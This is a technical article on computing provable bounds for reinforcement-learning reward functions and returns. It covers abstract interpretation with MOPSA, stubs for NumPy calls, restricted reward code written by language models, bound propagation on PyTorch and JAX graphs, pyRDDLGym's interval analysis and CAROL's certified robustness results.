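Substituting the new values shows that a step without input multiplies Q by exactly 0.8. The input can then raise √Q by at most 1. If √Q is at most q before a step, it is at most √0.8·q + 1 afterwards, so the bound is stable at q = 1/(1 − √0.8), or about 9.47. Within this ellipse, the output y1 lies in [−21.2, 21.2]. This bound is about 50% wider than the true range, but it holds for any number of steps. Miné credits Feret with an ellipsoid domain that tracks quadratic relations of this kind in digital filters.

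### Where reward code contains loops

Many loops in reward code have a fixed length because they run over joints, fingers, waypoints or, as in mjlab, the terms of the reward. Once the configuration is fixed, an analyser can unroll such a loop. Unrolling a loop over reward terms also lets the analyser use each term's own function and weight, instead of one description covering all of them.

Loops of unknown length usually lie outside the reward function. The simulator calls the function at every step, and values such as a running average, a counter or the previous distance persist between calls. As with the pendulum's speed, bounds on these stored values must come from analyzing the simulation loop or from an assumption. Bounding the reward summed over simulated steps, as some existing tools do, also requires analyzing the simulation loop.

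Other loops don't appear in the reward code at all, because they run inside vectorised calls, which process a whole array at once. The joint penalty could be a single line:

```
r = -sum(abs(joint_error))
```

Isaac Lab computes its joint-velocity penalty this way, squaring an array and summing over the joints. An analyser that stepped into the library would find a loop and might have to apply widening. A dedicated rule for `sum` avoids this. If an array has n entries, each in [a, b], their sum lies in [na, nb], which gives 12 and 48 for the two joint penalties. The rule requires n, which doesn't appear in the line of code above.

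## Calls into NumPy and the simulator: what an analyser can know

An analyser can follow arithmetic and loops line by line, but much reward code also calls libraries. The invented reward below encourages a robot hand to approach a target without pressing hard on anything. It uses NumPy, the standard array library for Python.

```
dist = np.linalg.norm(hand - target)
force = sim.contact_force()
r = -dist - 0.01*np.clip(force, 0, 100)
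```

The arrays `hand` and `target` each contain three coordinates in [−1, 1] metres. `norm` computes the length of a vector, and a physics engine supplies the contact force in newtons. The hand can be up to √12 (about 3.46) metres from the target. If the force can reach 100 newtons, the true range of the reward is [−4.46, 0]. This range, like all figures below without a named source, was calculated by hand.

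A sound analyser with no information about the three calls must assign top to each result, so the reward bound is (−∞, +∞). It must also drop its bounds on the contents of any array passed to these calls, because an unknown Python function can change any array it receives.

### Summaries written by hand

A stub is a hand-written summary that the analyser uses in place of a function's code. A stub for `norm` might give only a lower limit of 0, or it might also compute an upper limit from the ranges of the coordinates. The table shows how the reward bound depends on what the analyst supplies.

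| Norm | Clip | Contact force | Reward bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| unknown | stub | unknown | (−∞, +∞) |
| at least 0 | stub | unknown | (−∞, 0] |
| range from the coordinates | stub | unknown | [−4.46, 0] |
| range from the coordinates | stub | assumed in [0, 50] | [−3.96, 0] |

The bound in the third row is already tight. It needs no information about the physics engine, because the clip limits any number it receives. The last row gives a narrower bound but relies on an assumption about the simulator. If a hard collision produces 80 newtons at the greatest distance, the reward is −4.26, which is outside the computed range. The stub for the norm does not have this risk, because geometry guarantees its bound.

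*A Multilanguage Static Analysis of Python Programs with Native C Extensions* (Monat, Ouadjaout and Miné) warns that stubs take time to write and can be imprecise or wrong. A wrong stub makes the whole analysis unsound, since the analyser never examines the real code. Ready-made summaries don't solve these problems. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Static Type Analysis by Abstract Interpretation of Python Programs* (2020), used type annotations from Typeshed, a public collection, to cover Python's standard library. These annotations don't list the exceptions a function can raise. They would also be too weak for a reward bound, because "returns a float" allows every number.

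### When the source gives a worse bound than a stub

Analysing the library's own code avoids the risk of a wrong stub, but it can produce a looser range. For an ordinary vector of real numbers, NumPy's `norm` takes the square root of the vector's dot product with itself. Each coordinate of `hand - target` lies in [−2, 2]. The multiplication rule gives [−4, 4] for each product, even though a square can't be negative, so the computed range for the sum of the three is [−12, 12].

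NumPy returns NaN for the square root of a negative number, so the analyser must report that the distance is either in [0, 3.46] or NaN. If the analyser also applies widening to the loop inside the dot product, it loses the upper bound on the distance. A one-line stub avoids both problems.

The contact force is even harder to bound. Physics engines typically compute it with an iterative solver, from quantities such as masses and speeds. An analyser would need bounds on the whole simulator's state, and widening in the solver's loop could easily lose them. Clipping the force reading makes this analysis unnecessary.

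### How MOPSA follows Python values

MOPSA is an open-source analyser from French research institutions that can analyse Python, C and programs that mix the two. Its value analysis for Python builds on a prototype from *Static Value Analysis of Python Programs by Abstract Interpretation* (Fromherz, Ouadjaout and Miné, 2018). A Python variable can hold a number and later hold text, so the analysis keeps a separate description for each type. For example, a variable might be described as "either None or a number in [0, 10]", where None is Python's marker for a missing value.

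The types of `a` and `b` determine which code runs for `a + b`. Python first looks for an addition method on `a`, and in some cases tries one on `b` instead. The analyser has to work out which method runs before it can apply the rule for adding intervals. Fromherz and colleagues used intervals for both integers and floating-point numbers, and optionally added octagons or polyhedra.

The relational domains cover only variables that certainly contain numbers at the current point in the program. This can affect a progress reward that uses None on the first step:

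```
if prev is None: r = 0
else: r = prev - dist
```

Before the test, `prev` might be None, so an octagon can't relate it to `dist`. Inside the `else` branch, `prev` must be a number, but the octagon includes only its range, not its relation to `dist`. If both distances lie in [0, 10], the reward bound is [−10, 10], even if the octagon had previously limited their difference to 0.1. Setting `prev` to the initial distance before the first step avoids the problem.

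Relational domains were also slow. Fromherz and colleagues analysed three benchmark programs totalling about 270 lines. Intervals took less than 3 seconds and raised five false alarms. Octagons took more than 10 minutes and raised three. Polyhedra proved two of the programs correct in under 5 seconds but did not finish the third within 30 minutes. Each octagon or polyhedron contained every variable and object attribute in the program, because the prototype could not split the variables and attributes into smaller groups.

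Two years later, polyhedra analysis was still slow. Monat, Ouadjaout and Miné (2020), in *Value and Allocation Sensitivity in Static Python Analyses*, report that analysing a 74-line numerical program took 1.7 seconds with intervals and 8.7 minutes with polyhedra. Many reward functions are about that long, though the number of variables affects analysis time more than the number of lines does.

In their main experiment, on 14 programs with about 9,300 lines in total, adding intervals to MOPSA's type analysis reduced the number of possible list-index errors from 2,214 to 228 and increased analysis time from 4 to 13 minutes. A range that proves an index valid can still be far too wide to serve as a reward bound.

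### Crossing from Python into C

One in five of the 200 most downloaded Python libraries on GitHub contains C code, according to Monat and colleagues. Their 2021 analysis follows a call from Python into C and back. At each crossing, it checks that the objects have the right form for the other language. It uses one numeric domain for both languages, so an octagon can relate a Python variable to a C variable.

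They illustrate the need for this with a counter written in C. The Python code adds 2ᵖ − 1 to the counter and then adds 1. For p up to 30, the result is 2ᵖ. For p = 31, the 32-bit counter overflows without warning and becomes −2³¹, and for larger p Python raises an exception. MOPSA detects all of these cases. A stub that treated the counter as an ordinary Python integer, which has no size limit, would miss the negative value.

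In another example, a Python loop calls the counter between 1 and 100 times. Intervals bound the loop index by [0, 99] but can't bound the number of calls, so the counter could have any 32-bit value. Octagons record that the counter always equals the index plus 1, which proves the result correct. The same relation between a total and a loop index bounded the joint penalty.

Even this analysis depends partly on hand-written models. Monat and colleagues wrote models for 64 functions of the interface between Python and C and reused the interpreter's own C code for another 60. They have no formal proof that the models match the interpreter.

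### Six libraries and one unproved range

Monat and colleagues evaluated the analysis on the unit tests of six libraries. The two percentages in the table are the shares of run-time error checks that MOPSA proved safe. The last column shows the number of assertions in the tests, which state what the code should compute.

| Library | Lines of C | Lines of Python | Tests analysed | Time | C checks | Python checks | Assertions proved |
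|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| noise | 722 | 675 | 15 of 15 | 19 s | 99.6% | 100.0% | 0 of 21 |
| ahocorasick | 3,541 | 1,336 | 46 of 92 | 59 s | 93.1% | 98.0% | 30 of 88 |
| levenshtein | 5,441 | 357 | 17 of 17 | 1.6 min | 79.9% | 93.2% | 0 of 38 |
| cdistance | 1,433 | 912 | 28 of 28 | 1.9 min | 95.3% | 98.3% | 88 of 207 |
| llist | 2,829 | 1,686 | 167 of 194 | 4.3 min | 99.0% | 98.8% | 235 of 691 |
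| bitarray | 3,244 | 2,597 | 159 of 216 | 4.6 min | 96.3% | 94.6% | 97 of 374 |

The `noise` library is the closest match to reward code. It generates Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern, and its tests assert that the values lie in [−1, 1], which is the same kind of statement as a reward bound. MOPSA proved none of the 21 assertions, although it ruled out almost every run-time error in the same code. The library computes its values with repeated nonlinear arithmetic, and the analysis used intervals.

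Across all six libraries, MOPSA proved 450 of 1,419 assertions, or about 32%. Proving such assertions was not the main goal, and Monat and colleagues left improvements to the underlying C and Python analyses for later. We can infer little about NumPy from these results, because they chose libraries without external dependencies. They also looked for complete applications to analyse, but these lacked a clear starting point or had large dependencies such as NumPy.

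### What MOPSA supports in 2026

*MOPSA 1.2 released!* (Miné, 2025) announced version 1.2 in July 2025, and MOPSA's home page still listed it as the latest release in September 2026. The documentation shipped with this version describes the C analysis as actively developed, and the analyses of Python and of mixed programs as working on real examples but "not actively developed".

NumPy is the main obstacle to analysing reward code. MOPSA's *User Manual* says that the analyser needs either a program's full source or stubs for the missing parts, and that it comes with stubs for only part of Python's standard library. MOPSA's change log lists small repairs to the Python analysis up to version 1.2 and doesn't mention NumPy.

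The mixed analysis also requires Python 3.8, but the current version of NumPy, 2.5.0, supports only Python 3.12 to 3.14 (NumPy, 2026). An older NumPy would remove this conflict, but the analyser would still have to process a large body of C code. To bound the reward given at the start of this section, an analyst would do better to write stubs for `norm` and `clip`.

MOPSA computes floating-point ranges, and version 1.2 corrects a rounding rule in its floating-point domain. MOPSA also has relational domains for mixed programs, but Monat and colleagues made intervals the default after finding that the relational domains did not scale to real examples. Version 1.2 adds an experimental relational domain, and MOPSA now warns users when an analysis relies on a prototype.

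MOPSA reports possible errors and doesn't directly return a reward bound. A user can check a bound by adding an assertion such as `assert -5 <= r <= 0`, since the Python analysis reports assertions that might fail. If MOPSA raises no alarm, the bound is proved, subject to any unsupported features it reports. An alarm may be false.

### One cell for a whole array

Even with good stubs, the analyser needs a way to describe arrays. The simplest, called smashing, uses a single variable whose range covers every element. MOPSA does this for Python lists and tracks their length separately.

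Suppose an array q contains the three joint angles of a robot's leg, in radians. The sideways hip angle lies in [−0.5, 0.5], the thigh angle in [0, 1.5] and the knee angle in [−2.5, −1]. An analyser that represents the whole array with one shared cell gives that cell the range [−2.5, 1.5], the smallest that covers all three angles. A reward of −(q[2] + 1.5)² encourages a knee angle near −1.5. Its true range is [−1, 0], but the analyser uses the shared cell's range for q[2] and returns [−9, 0].

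A single cell also can't record relations between elements. An octagon can't express a limit such as "the left and right knees differ by at most 0.1" when the same variable represents both knees.

The analyser loses more precision when the code changes one element. It must keep the old range for the elements that did not change, so it can widen the cell's range but cannot narrow it. After a loop clips each joint angle to [−2, 2] in turn, the cell's range is still [−2.5, 1.5]. A stub for the single call `np.clip(q, -2, 2)` avoids this because the call creates a new array, whose cell has the range [−2, 1.5].

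Interval analysis can bound some functions without losing precision. For example, if every element lies in [a, b], so does the average. The analyser can apply this rule only if the code calls an averaging function for which it has a stub. *Static Type and Value Analysis by Abstract Interpretation of Python Programs* (Monat, 2021) gives a loop that averages between 5 and 10 numbers, each in [0, 20]. Interval analysis finds no upper limit for the running total, so it finds none for the average either. A call to an averaging function with a stub would give [0, 20].

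Using one cell per element restores the exact range for the knee reward. Twelve joints need only twelve cells, so this is practical for most robots. An 84 × 84 camera image would need 7,056, far too many for polyhedra. Separate cells help only if the analyser can determine which element the code reads. If a configuration file supplies the index, the result must again cover every joint the index could select.

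A compromise is to divide the array into consecutive parts with one cell each. If a four-legged robot's array lists four hips, then four thighs, then four knees, three cells are enough to separate the joint types. If it lists the joints leg by leg, the knees are at positions 2, 5, 8 and 11, and separating the joint types takes twelve cells.

Sometimes a single number can describe a whole array. *From Language Models to Control Policies* checks programs that control a steel rolling mill. Each program receives an array of 501 0s and 1s that marks the permitted reductions in thickness. The 1s always come first, so the position of the last 1 describes the whole array. Using this description, the solver Z3 proved three safety properties for all 174 programs in the study.

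### Limiting what the code may call

Instead of extending the analyser to cover more libraries, a designer can limit the functions that reward code may call. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a language model write reward functions, mostly for small grid worlds. The functions ran in a restricted environment that offered only `math`, `abs`, `min`, `max`, `len` and similar tools. A typical function might look like this:

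```
bonus = 0
if info["carrying"] and not state.get("got_key"):
    bonus = 0.2
    state["got_key"] = True
return reward + bonus, state
```

The dictionary `info` describes the current situation, and `state` stores values between steps of an episode. If the task's own reward lies in [0, 1], the bound for one step is [0, 1.2]. An analyser needs rules for very few functions to find this bound.

The restriction doesn't guarantee a finite bound or a reasonable one. Wang and colleagues asked the model for bonuses between 0.01 and 0.5, but this was only an instruction in the prompt. Their validation checks for syntax errors and for crashes on a few dummy inputs, so a function that multiplied the reward by a million could pass. A running total stored in `state` is another difficulty because it can grow from step to step.

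A one-step bound can also miss an error in the stored values. If the code above did not set `got_key`, the agent would receive the 0.2 bonus on every step while carrying the key. The one-step bound would still be [0, 1.2], but the bonuses over 100 steps could total 20 instead of 0.2. Wang and colleagues call such repeated bonuses reward flooding, one of the two most common failures in their study.

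A short list of functions was enough to write useful rewards for some tasks. In a grid world where the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal, success rose from 2.3% without extra rewards to 97.6% with rewards that the model had revised after feedback. For reaching tasks with a simulated arm, the surrounding program supplied the distance to the target as an entry in `info`, so the reward function does not have to compute a norm. The analyst still has to justify a range for that entry.

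### Checking the syntax tree

The 29 pattern checks in *From Language Models to Control Policies* search a program's syntax tree, which represents the structure of its code. They apply to control programs, but the method would work equally well on reward code.

A pattern check guarantees only that the pattern is present. For example, a check that looked for a clip anywhere in the code would accept this:

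```
safe = np.clip(r, -10, 10)
return r
```

A stricter check can prove a bound by confirming that the only `return` statement has the form `return np.clip(..., -10, 10)` and that the program hasn't replaced `np.clip` with another function. The result then lies in [−10, 10] unless it is NaN. Nothing else in the code matters, so the check works even if the reward calls an unknown simulator. As with any outer clip, the bound gives no information about the terms inside.

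*From Language Models to Control Policies* adds an interval analysis with rules for `np.clip`, `min`, `max`, rounding and branches. For 55% of the programs, the analysis could not confirm that the thickness reduction stayed within its limits. Every program used the array of permitted reductions to set this value, which probably explains many of the failures. The paper also shows intervals losing precision in ordinary subtraction. The current thickness lies in [5, 110] and the target in [5, 15], so intervals bound the difference by [−10, 105]. The slabs in the study's tests are never thinner than their target, so the lower bound for them should be 0.

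A third layer of the audit shows the danger of mishandling unknown calls. It translates each program into formulas for Z3, but it can't translate calls such as `np.where` or most uses of arrays. In an early version, a variable kept its old value when the translator failed to process a new assignment. Z3 then "proved" for 63 programs that a thicker slab always gets at least as large a reduction, but in those proofs the reduction was a constant. The corrected translator treats such variables as unknown. Z3 can no longer prove the property for any of the 174 programs, so the audit tests it on 207 inputs instead.

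The whole audit takes a median of 0.05 seconds per program, so a designer could run it on every candidate that a language model writes.

### Bounds on PyTorch and JAX graphs

Many robot simulators compute rewards with PyTorch or JAX, two libraries for numerical computing and machine learning. Both can record a calculation as a computation graph, in which each node is one operation. auto_LiRPA for PyTorch and jax_verify for JAX compute bounds on the outputs of such graphs. Both tools were built to verify neural networks, but a reward made of supported operations is also a computation graph.

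The simplest method applies interval rules at each node. A more precise method bounds each node below and above by linear functions of the inputs. This preserves some relations between variables, so it gives exactly 1 for a − b in the heating example.

These tools usually describe the allowed inputs as a box or as all points within some distance of a centre. Neither can directly express that two distances differ by at most 0.1. The analyst can often rewrite the inputs to include the constraint. For the discounted progress reward, let the inputs be the old distance d in [0, 10] and the change s in [−0.1, 0.1]. The reward becomes

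d − 0.99·(d + s) = 0.01·d − 0.99·s.

Linear bounds give the exact range, [−0.099, 0.199], which octagon analysis required a linear program to find. Interval analysis of the left-hand side gives about [−10, 10.1].

The method does not, however, improve the lower bound on the uprightness formula, 1 − 2(x² + y²). The bound stays at −3 instead of rising to −1, even when the input region is the disc x² + y² ≤ 1, which includes the constraint that intervals lacked. This is because the method replaces each square with a linear upper bound, and the lowest one on [−1, 1] is the constant 1, so the upper bound on the sum of the squares is 2.

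PyTorch's tracing runs the code on sample inputs and records only the operations that occur, so it omits any branch those inputs don't reach. If an analyst traces the heating code at 10 degrees, the graph omits the branch for temperatures of at least 19. The computed range is then [−2, 0], although the code can return 11. JAX normally stops with an error when an `if` depends on a traced value.

Programmers can avoid this by using `where`, which computes both alternatives and selects one. A simple interval rule for `where` doesn't use the condition to narrow the temperature, so it returns the same [−11, 11] as an analyser that ignores the guard. Writing the warmth term as `clamp(temp - 19, min=0)` gives the exact range, [−2, 11].

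Readings from the simulator can cause a similar error. If the reward function fetches the contact force from the environment while PyTorch records the graph, the trace can store that reading as a constant. The bound then covers only that value. To cover other values, the programmer has to pass the force as an input and give it a range. Isaac Lab's reward terms read velocities and other measurements from the environment this way, so they would need rewriting first.

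Bound-propagation tools also typically calculate in ordinary floating point without rounding their bounds outwards, so the bounds can be slightly too narrow. A strict guarantee requires an added margin for rounding error.

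## Two tools that bound reward over an episode: pyRDDLGym and CAROL

Multiplying a one-step reward bound by the number of steps gives a sound bound on the total, but it assumes the worst reward can occur at every step, even when the dynamics rule that out. pyRDDLGym and CAROL instead follow the state from one step to the next, pyRDDLGym for planning models and CAROL for neural networks that control simulated robots. As before, figures without a named source are hand calculations.

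### A language that needs no widening

pyRDDLGym builds Gym environments from models written in RDDL, the Relational Dynamic Influence Diagram Language. A model contains one expression for each variable and one for the reward. An invented water tank could look like this, with `level'` as the level after the step:

```
cpfs {
    rain = Uniform(0, 4);
    level' = level - release + rain;
};
reward = -abs[level - 50];
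```

Suppose the tank starts at 50 and the release is always 2. The level is in [48, 52] after one step and in [46, 54] after two, so the lower bound on the reward falls by 2 per step. Summing the bounds over ten steps gives [−90, 0] for the total reward. These bounds are exact, because a drought produces the minimum and rainfall of 2 at every step produces the maximum.

Several rules of the language make this easy to automate. According to pyRDDLGym's *RDDL Language Description*, a variable's expression can't depend on itself, directly or through other variables. *pyRDDLGym* (Taitler, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2022) describes how the software sorts the variables so that it computes each one after everything it depends on. Sums and products run over a finite list of objects, such as the reservoirs in a network. The only other repetition is the simulation itself, and the model file fixes its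 number of steps. An analyser can therefore make one pass through the expressions per step and never needs widening.

RDDL also had few operations at first. The *RDDL Tutorial* (2014) from ICAPS, a conference on automated planning, lists logic, arithmetic, comparisons, conditionals and four probability distributions. Later versions of RDDL add many functions and distributions, but each addition needs only one more transfer function.

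The exception is external Python code. Models have been able to call arbitrary Python functions since version 2.5, according to pyRDDLGym's *Getting Started*. One pyRDDLGym example uses such calls to build a version of the video game Pong that an agent plays from pixels. A sound analyser needs a stub for these calls, as it does for NumPy.

### Ten steps of a reservoir network

For the interval analysis in pyRDDLGym, the user supplies the policy, the rule that chooses the actions, as a function that takes a range for each state variable and returns a range for each action. The documentation demonstrates this on three connected reservoirs over ten steps, using two policies. One releases a tenth of each reservoir's water level, and the other allows any release from 0 to 80. The analysis bounds the reward at each step, and the example adds up these bounds without discounting.

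| Release | All possible noise | Noise from 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the level | [−6,000, 18,861] | [−1,529, 8,799] |
| Anything from 0 to 80 | [−6,000, 24,000] | [−4,000, 24,000] |

The documentation calls the minimum of −6,000 uninformative and attributes it to noise with infinite support. A normal distribution, for example, can produce any number, so its interval is (−∞, +∞). The return bound is still finite, so something in the model must limit the reward. The minimum is the same for both policies and averages exactly −600 per step, which suggests that the analysis reaches the model's worst possible reward at every step, whatever the policy does.

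The 24,000 doesn't change when the analysis excludes extreme noise, so it has a different cause, probably the wide release range. This range allows every sequence of releases between 0 and 80, including sequences that only someone who knew the future rainfall could choose. The 24,000 is therefore an upper limit for all controllers that stay within the range, and a particular controller may not come close to it.

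The table doesn't show which policy is better, because the ranges overlap in both columns. The bounds would prove that one policy always earns more only if its lower bound exceeded the other's upper bound.

Besides the reward, the analysis returns a range for every named quantity, such as rainfall, overflow and water level, at every step. If a modeller gave each reward term its own variable, the analysis would also return a range for each term, which helps to find faults that an outer clip hides.

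Because the policy function returns only ranges, the analysis loses the relation between the level and the release. Suppose the invented tank has a level in [40, 60], gets no rain and releases a tenth of its water. The true next level is 0.9 times the old one, so it lies in [36, 54]. The policy function returns [4, 6] for the release, and subtracting this from [40, 60] gives [34, 56]. This range is wider because it includes the lowest level with the largest release and the highest level with the smallest release.

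This error compounds because each step makes the true range 10% narrower and the computed range 10% wider. After ten steps the true level lies in [13.9, 21.0], while the computed range is [−8.6, 43.4], which includes negative amounts of water. An octagon could avoid this by recording that level minus release lies in [36, 54].

### What percentile noise gives up

For the last column of the table, pyRDDLGym replaces the full range of each noise variable with the range between its 5th and 95th percentiles. For normally distributed noise, these are 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the mean. This makes the return range 58% narrower for the policy that releases a tenth of the level, but only 7% narrower for the other policy.

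The result is no longer sound, because each noise value falls outside its range 10% of the time. The documentation describes the loss as "slight statistical significance", but the chance that at least one value falls outside its range grows with the number of noise terms. The example has three reservoirs and ten steps, so an episode contains 30 noise terms if each reservoir draws its own rainfall at each step. If the draws are also independent, all 30 stay inside their ranges with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

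The computed range can still contain far more than 4% of all returns. If the return were the sum of 30 independent normal terms, each with standard deviation 1, the percentile method would give [−49.3, 49.3]. The sum has a standard deviation of only about 5.5, so it would almost always fall within that range.

The method is much less reliable when a single extreme value matters. Suppose the reward subtracts 1,000 whenever rainfall at any reservoir exceeds its 95th percentile. The percentile analysis excludes such rainfall, so it leaves out the penalty. But in an episode with 30 independent rainfall draws, the probability of incurring the penalty at least once is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

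One remedy is to start from the probability wanted for the whole episode. In *Bounded-Error Policy Optimization for Mixed Discrete-Continuous MDPs via Constraint Generation*, Gimelfarb, Taitler and Sanner (2025) restrict the noise at each step to a range that has probability p. Their guarantee then holds with probability pᵀ over T steps, and they choose p to reach a target. For 95% over 30 separate noise terms, each term's range must have probability 0.95^(1/30), or about 99.83%. For normal noise, this means widening each range from ±1.645 to ±3.14 standard deviations, a factor of about 1.9, which raises the guarantee from 4% to 95%.

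If the real noise has limits, the modeller can use a distribution with the same limits, such as the uniform distribution in the tank model. The ordinary analysis then uses finite noise ranges and stays sound.

### How CAROL bounds a neural policy

*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* presents CAROL, which bounds a neural network's total reward when an adversary tampers with its observations. The adversary can shift each observed number by up to ε. The network chooses its action from the shifted observation, but the shift does not change the true state.

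CAROL treats the simulator as a black box, so it trains a second network to predict the next state and the reward. It then runs both networks on boxes:

1. Start from a single sampled state and a total reward of 0.
2. Widen the state box by ε on every side to get all possible observations.
3. Pass the observations through the policy to get a box of actions.
4. Pass the state and action boxes through the learned model, and widen the results by the model's measured error.
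5. Add the reward interval to the total, and repeat from step 2 for the chosen number of steps.

The lower end of the total is a bound for one starting state and one sequence of random events. CAROL averages this bound over many samples, so the result concerns the expected return under the worst adversary, and an individual episode can score lower than the average. The analysis in pyRDDLGym does not average, and it covers every outcome of the noise unless the user chooses percentiles.

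The paper gives a two-step example. The state starts at 1, the reward is the state plus the action, and the next state is the same sum plus zero-mean noise. The policy copies the observation, which the adversary can shift by up to 0.5 in either direction. The first action lies in [0.5, 1.5] and the next state, ignoring the noise, lies in [1.5, 2.5]. The second observation and action then lie in [1, 3], and the total reward lies in [4, 8]. Without an adversary, the expected total is 6. The interval is exact here because the total increases with both shifts.

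During training, CAROL adjusts the policy to raise its reward while keeping the gap between the ordinary return and this lower bound below a set limit. Boxes make each training step about twice as slow, because the program stores and updates a centre and a width for every number. Training uses a lookahead of only one step. For the final evaluation, CAROL switches to CROWN, a slower method that uses linear bounds and gives tighter results.

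### Results on four simulated robots

The experiments use four tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo: Hopper (a one-legged robot), Walker2d (a two-legged robot), HalfCheetah (a two-dimensional running robot) and Ant (a four-legged robot). The table shows the average reward per episode, with and without an attack on the observations. MBPO is the learning algorithm that CAROL extends.

| Task | MBPO, no attack | MBPO, attack | CAROL, no attack | CAROL, attack |
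|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,246 | 2,874 | 3,290 | 3,201 |
| Walker2d | 3,816 | 3,617 | 3,784 | 3,774 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,706 | 2,315 | 5,822 | 3,962 |
| Ant | 4,052 | 406 | 5,697 | 5,362 |

On Ant, MBPO lost 90% of its reward under attack and CAROL lost 6%. CAROL's robustness came with lower reward on HalfCheetah, where it received 24% less than MBPO without an attack. These losses were measured over 100 episodes with one kind of attack, and another kind could do more damage.

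The proved bounds cover much easier conditions than the attacks in the table. Those attacks shift each observed number by up to 0.05 or 0.075, depending on the task, but the main certification results allow shifts of only 1/255, or about 0.004. The bounds also cover far fewer steps than the 1,000 in a full episode. CAROL no longer gave good bounds at 10 steps on Ant or at 20 on HalfCheetah. For some combinations of policy and model, the verifier returned no valid number.

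Within these limits, CAROL's training consistently produced policies with better proved bounds than two other robust training methods, SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO. Those methods limit the effect of an attack on a single decision and don't aim to limit the loss over a sequence of decisions.

### Why the bounds loosen with every step

Part of the decline is real, because an adversary with more steps can do more harm, and the rest comes from the analysis. A small invented controller can separate the two. The state s starts at 0, and the action is −0.5 times the observation, which the adversary can shift by up to 0.5. The next state is s plus the action, and the reward is −|s|.

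| Steps | True minimum return | Lower bound from boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 5 | −1.53 | −4.09 |
| 10 | −4.00 | −51.7 |
| 20 | −9.00 | −3,314 |

The controller halves any deviation, so the true state never moves further than 0.5 from zero. The box analysis treats the state and the action as unrelated, so it combines a high state with an action meant for a low one. Each step therefore multiplies the width of the box by 1.5 before adding the effect of the new shift.

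The same problem occurs in the water tank, where the correction is milder. If a controller removes a fraction k of the deviation at each step, with k between 0 and 1, each step multiplies the width of the true range by 1 − k but the width of the box by 1 + k. A stronger correction therefore makes the system more stable but the computed bound looser.

Linear bounds carried through all the steps would be exact for the state in this example, because every operation on it is linear. A neural network isn't linear, so each step introduces some error, which later steps enlarge. Zonotopes or polyhedra could preserve more relations, but the CAROL paper notes that they take a lot of computation during training and may not provide the gradients that training needs.

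Errors in the learned model also accumulate. To measure their effect, the paper repeats the certification assuming a perfect model. The bounds improve, and those for Walker2d are reasonable over longer horizons, but the overall trend hardly changes. Most of the decline must therefore come from the adversary and from imprecise boxes.

The effect of a wide state box depends on the reward. In Taitler and colleagues' RDDL translation of Gym's cart-pole task, the agent earns 1 for each step in which the cart stays on its track and the pole stays within about 0.209 radians of upright. If the computed ranges stay inside both limits, the reward bound for that step is 1. Once the angle range crosses its limit, the bound becomes [0, 1]. If this first happens at step 16 and the range never narrows again, the proved minimum return is 15, however long the policy actually balances the pole.

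### What a CAROL certificate guarantees

CAROL's certificates hold only with a certain probability, because the learned model can be wrong. Let R be the true expected return under the worst adversary and R̂ the computed average over N samples. CAROL's main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≥ R̂ − √(V/(δN)) − (1 − (1 − δ_E)ᵀ)·C.

V is the variance of the sampled lower bounds, T is the number of steps, and δ_E is the probability that the model's error exceeds its stated limit in one step. The paper's charts show R̂/T before either subtraction.

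The first subtraction accounts for having only N samples. With the experiments' 25 starting states and 95% confidence, it is about 0.89 standard deviations of the sampled bounds.

The other subtraction allows for errors in the model. The experiments set δ_E to 0.1, so C is multiplied by 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65 after ten steps and by 0.88 after twenty. Percentile noise has the same problem, and in both cases the remedy is a much smaller probability per step.

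C grows with the number of steps as well. Let q be the product of two limits, one on how strongly the model can magnify a small change in its input and one on how strongly the policy can. C is then proportional to

(qᵀ + (1 − q)T − 1)/(1 − q)².

For q = 0.5, this expression is 16 after ten steps and 36 after twenty. For q = 1.5, it is 207 after ten steps and 13,257 after twenty. The guarantee therefore soon becomes useless if the networks can magnify errors.

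A separate theorem covers tasks with discrete states and actions and deterministic dynamics. It assumes that every reward lies between known limits r_min and r_max. Instead of the term with C, it subtracts T·(r_max − r_min), the largest possible error in the computed total.

As printed, this theorem gives a lower bound no better than the one its assumption already implies. The computed total is at most T·r_max, so after the subtraction the bound is at most T·r_min, and T rewards can't add up to less than that anyway. The version in the proof is more useful because it multiplies the subtraction by 1 − (1 − δ_E)ᵀ. For ten steps with rewards in [−16.27, 0], the pendulum's range, the printed version subtracts 162.7, while the version in the proof subtracts 1.6 if δ_E = 0.001. Both figures would double if the code wrote its squares as products and interval analysis returned [−16.27, 16.27].

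### Searching for the worst episode

The 2025 method by Gimelfarb and colleagues finds worst cases by optimisation instead of passing boxes from step to step. It represents the whole episode as one mathematical program, with the starting state, noise and actions as unknowns. A solver looks for the episode in which the current policy falls furthest short of the best possible plan. The method then improves the policy against all the bad episodes found so far, and repeats.

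The program contains every step, so it keeps the link between a tank's level and its release. The solver also returns a concrete bad episode for a designer to inspect. If the solver stops early, it still gives upper and lower bounds on the answer, and the gap between them shows how loose the result is.

This precision requires policies with a simple form, such as a few linear pieces. How hard the optimisation is depends on the model's formulas. The experiments used Gurobi, which replaces some nonlinear functions with piecewise-linear approximations, so a strict guarantee would have to account for the approximation error. The method also assumes that the reward is bounded.

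### Rounding errors in the return

All these calculations treat numbers as exact, but training code usually adds up rewards in 32-bit floating point. TorchLean, a library for the proof-checking language Lean, addresses this in its module *Float32 Interval Diagnostics for RL*, which computes intervals for discounted returns and several related training quantities. The module rounds every lower end down and every upper end up, so the interval covers the result of exact arithmetic.

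If the inputs are the rewards from one recorded episode, the interval contains the exact return for those rewards. A separate check tests whether each return computed by the ordinary 32-bit code lies inside its interval. An infinite or invalid endpoint is a sign of overflow or an unstable calculation.

The documentation describes these functions as "executable diagnostics" and keeps the formal proofs about intervals in other modules. A passed check is therefore a test result for one set of rewards and does not establish anything about other episodes or what the reward code could return.

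An analyst could pass in a bound on each step's reward instead of the recorded reward. For 200 pendulum steps with γ = 0.99, the result would be about [−1,409.3, 0]. Rounding would lower the minimum by at most about 0.02, far less than the error from assuming the worst reward at every step.

The module sometimes returns a looser interval to keep its definitions simple. For example, the objective of PPO, a widely used training algorithm, is the smaller of two products. If the products are 2.4 and 3, the objective is 2.4, but the module returns [2.4, 3], which covers both. This interval is too wide to measure the objective, but it still shows whether either product has overflowed.
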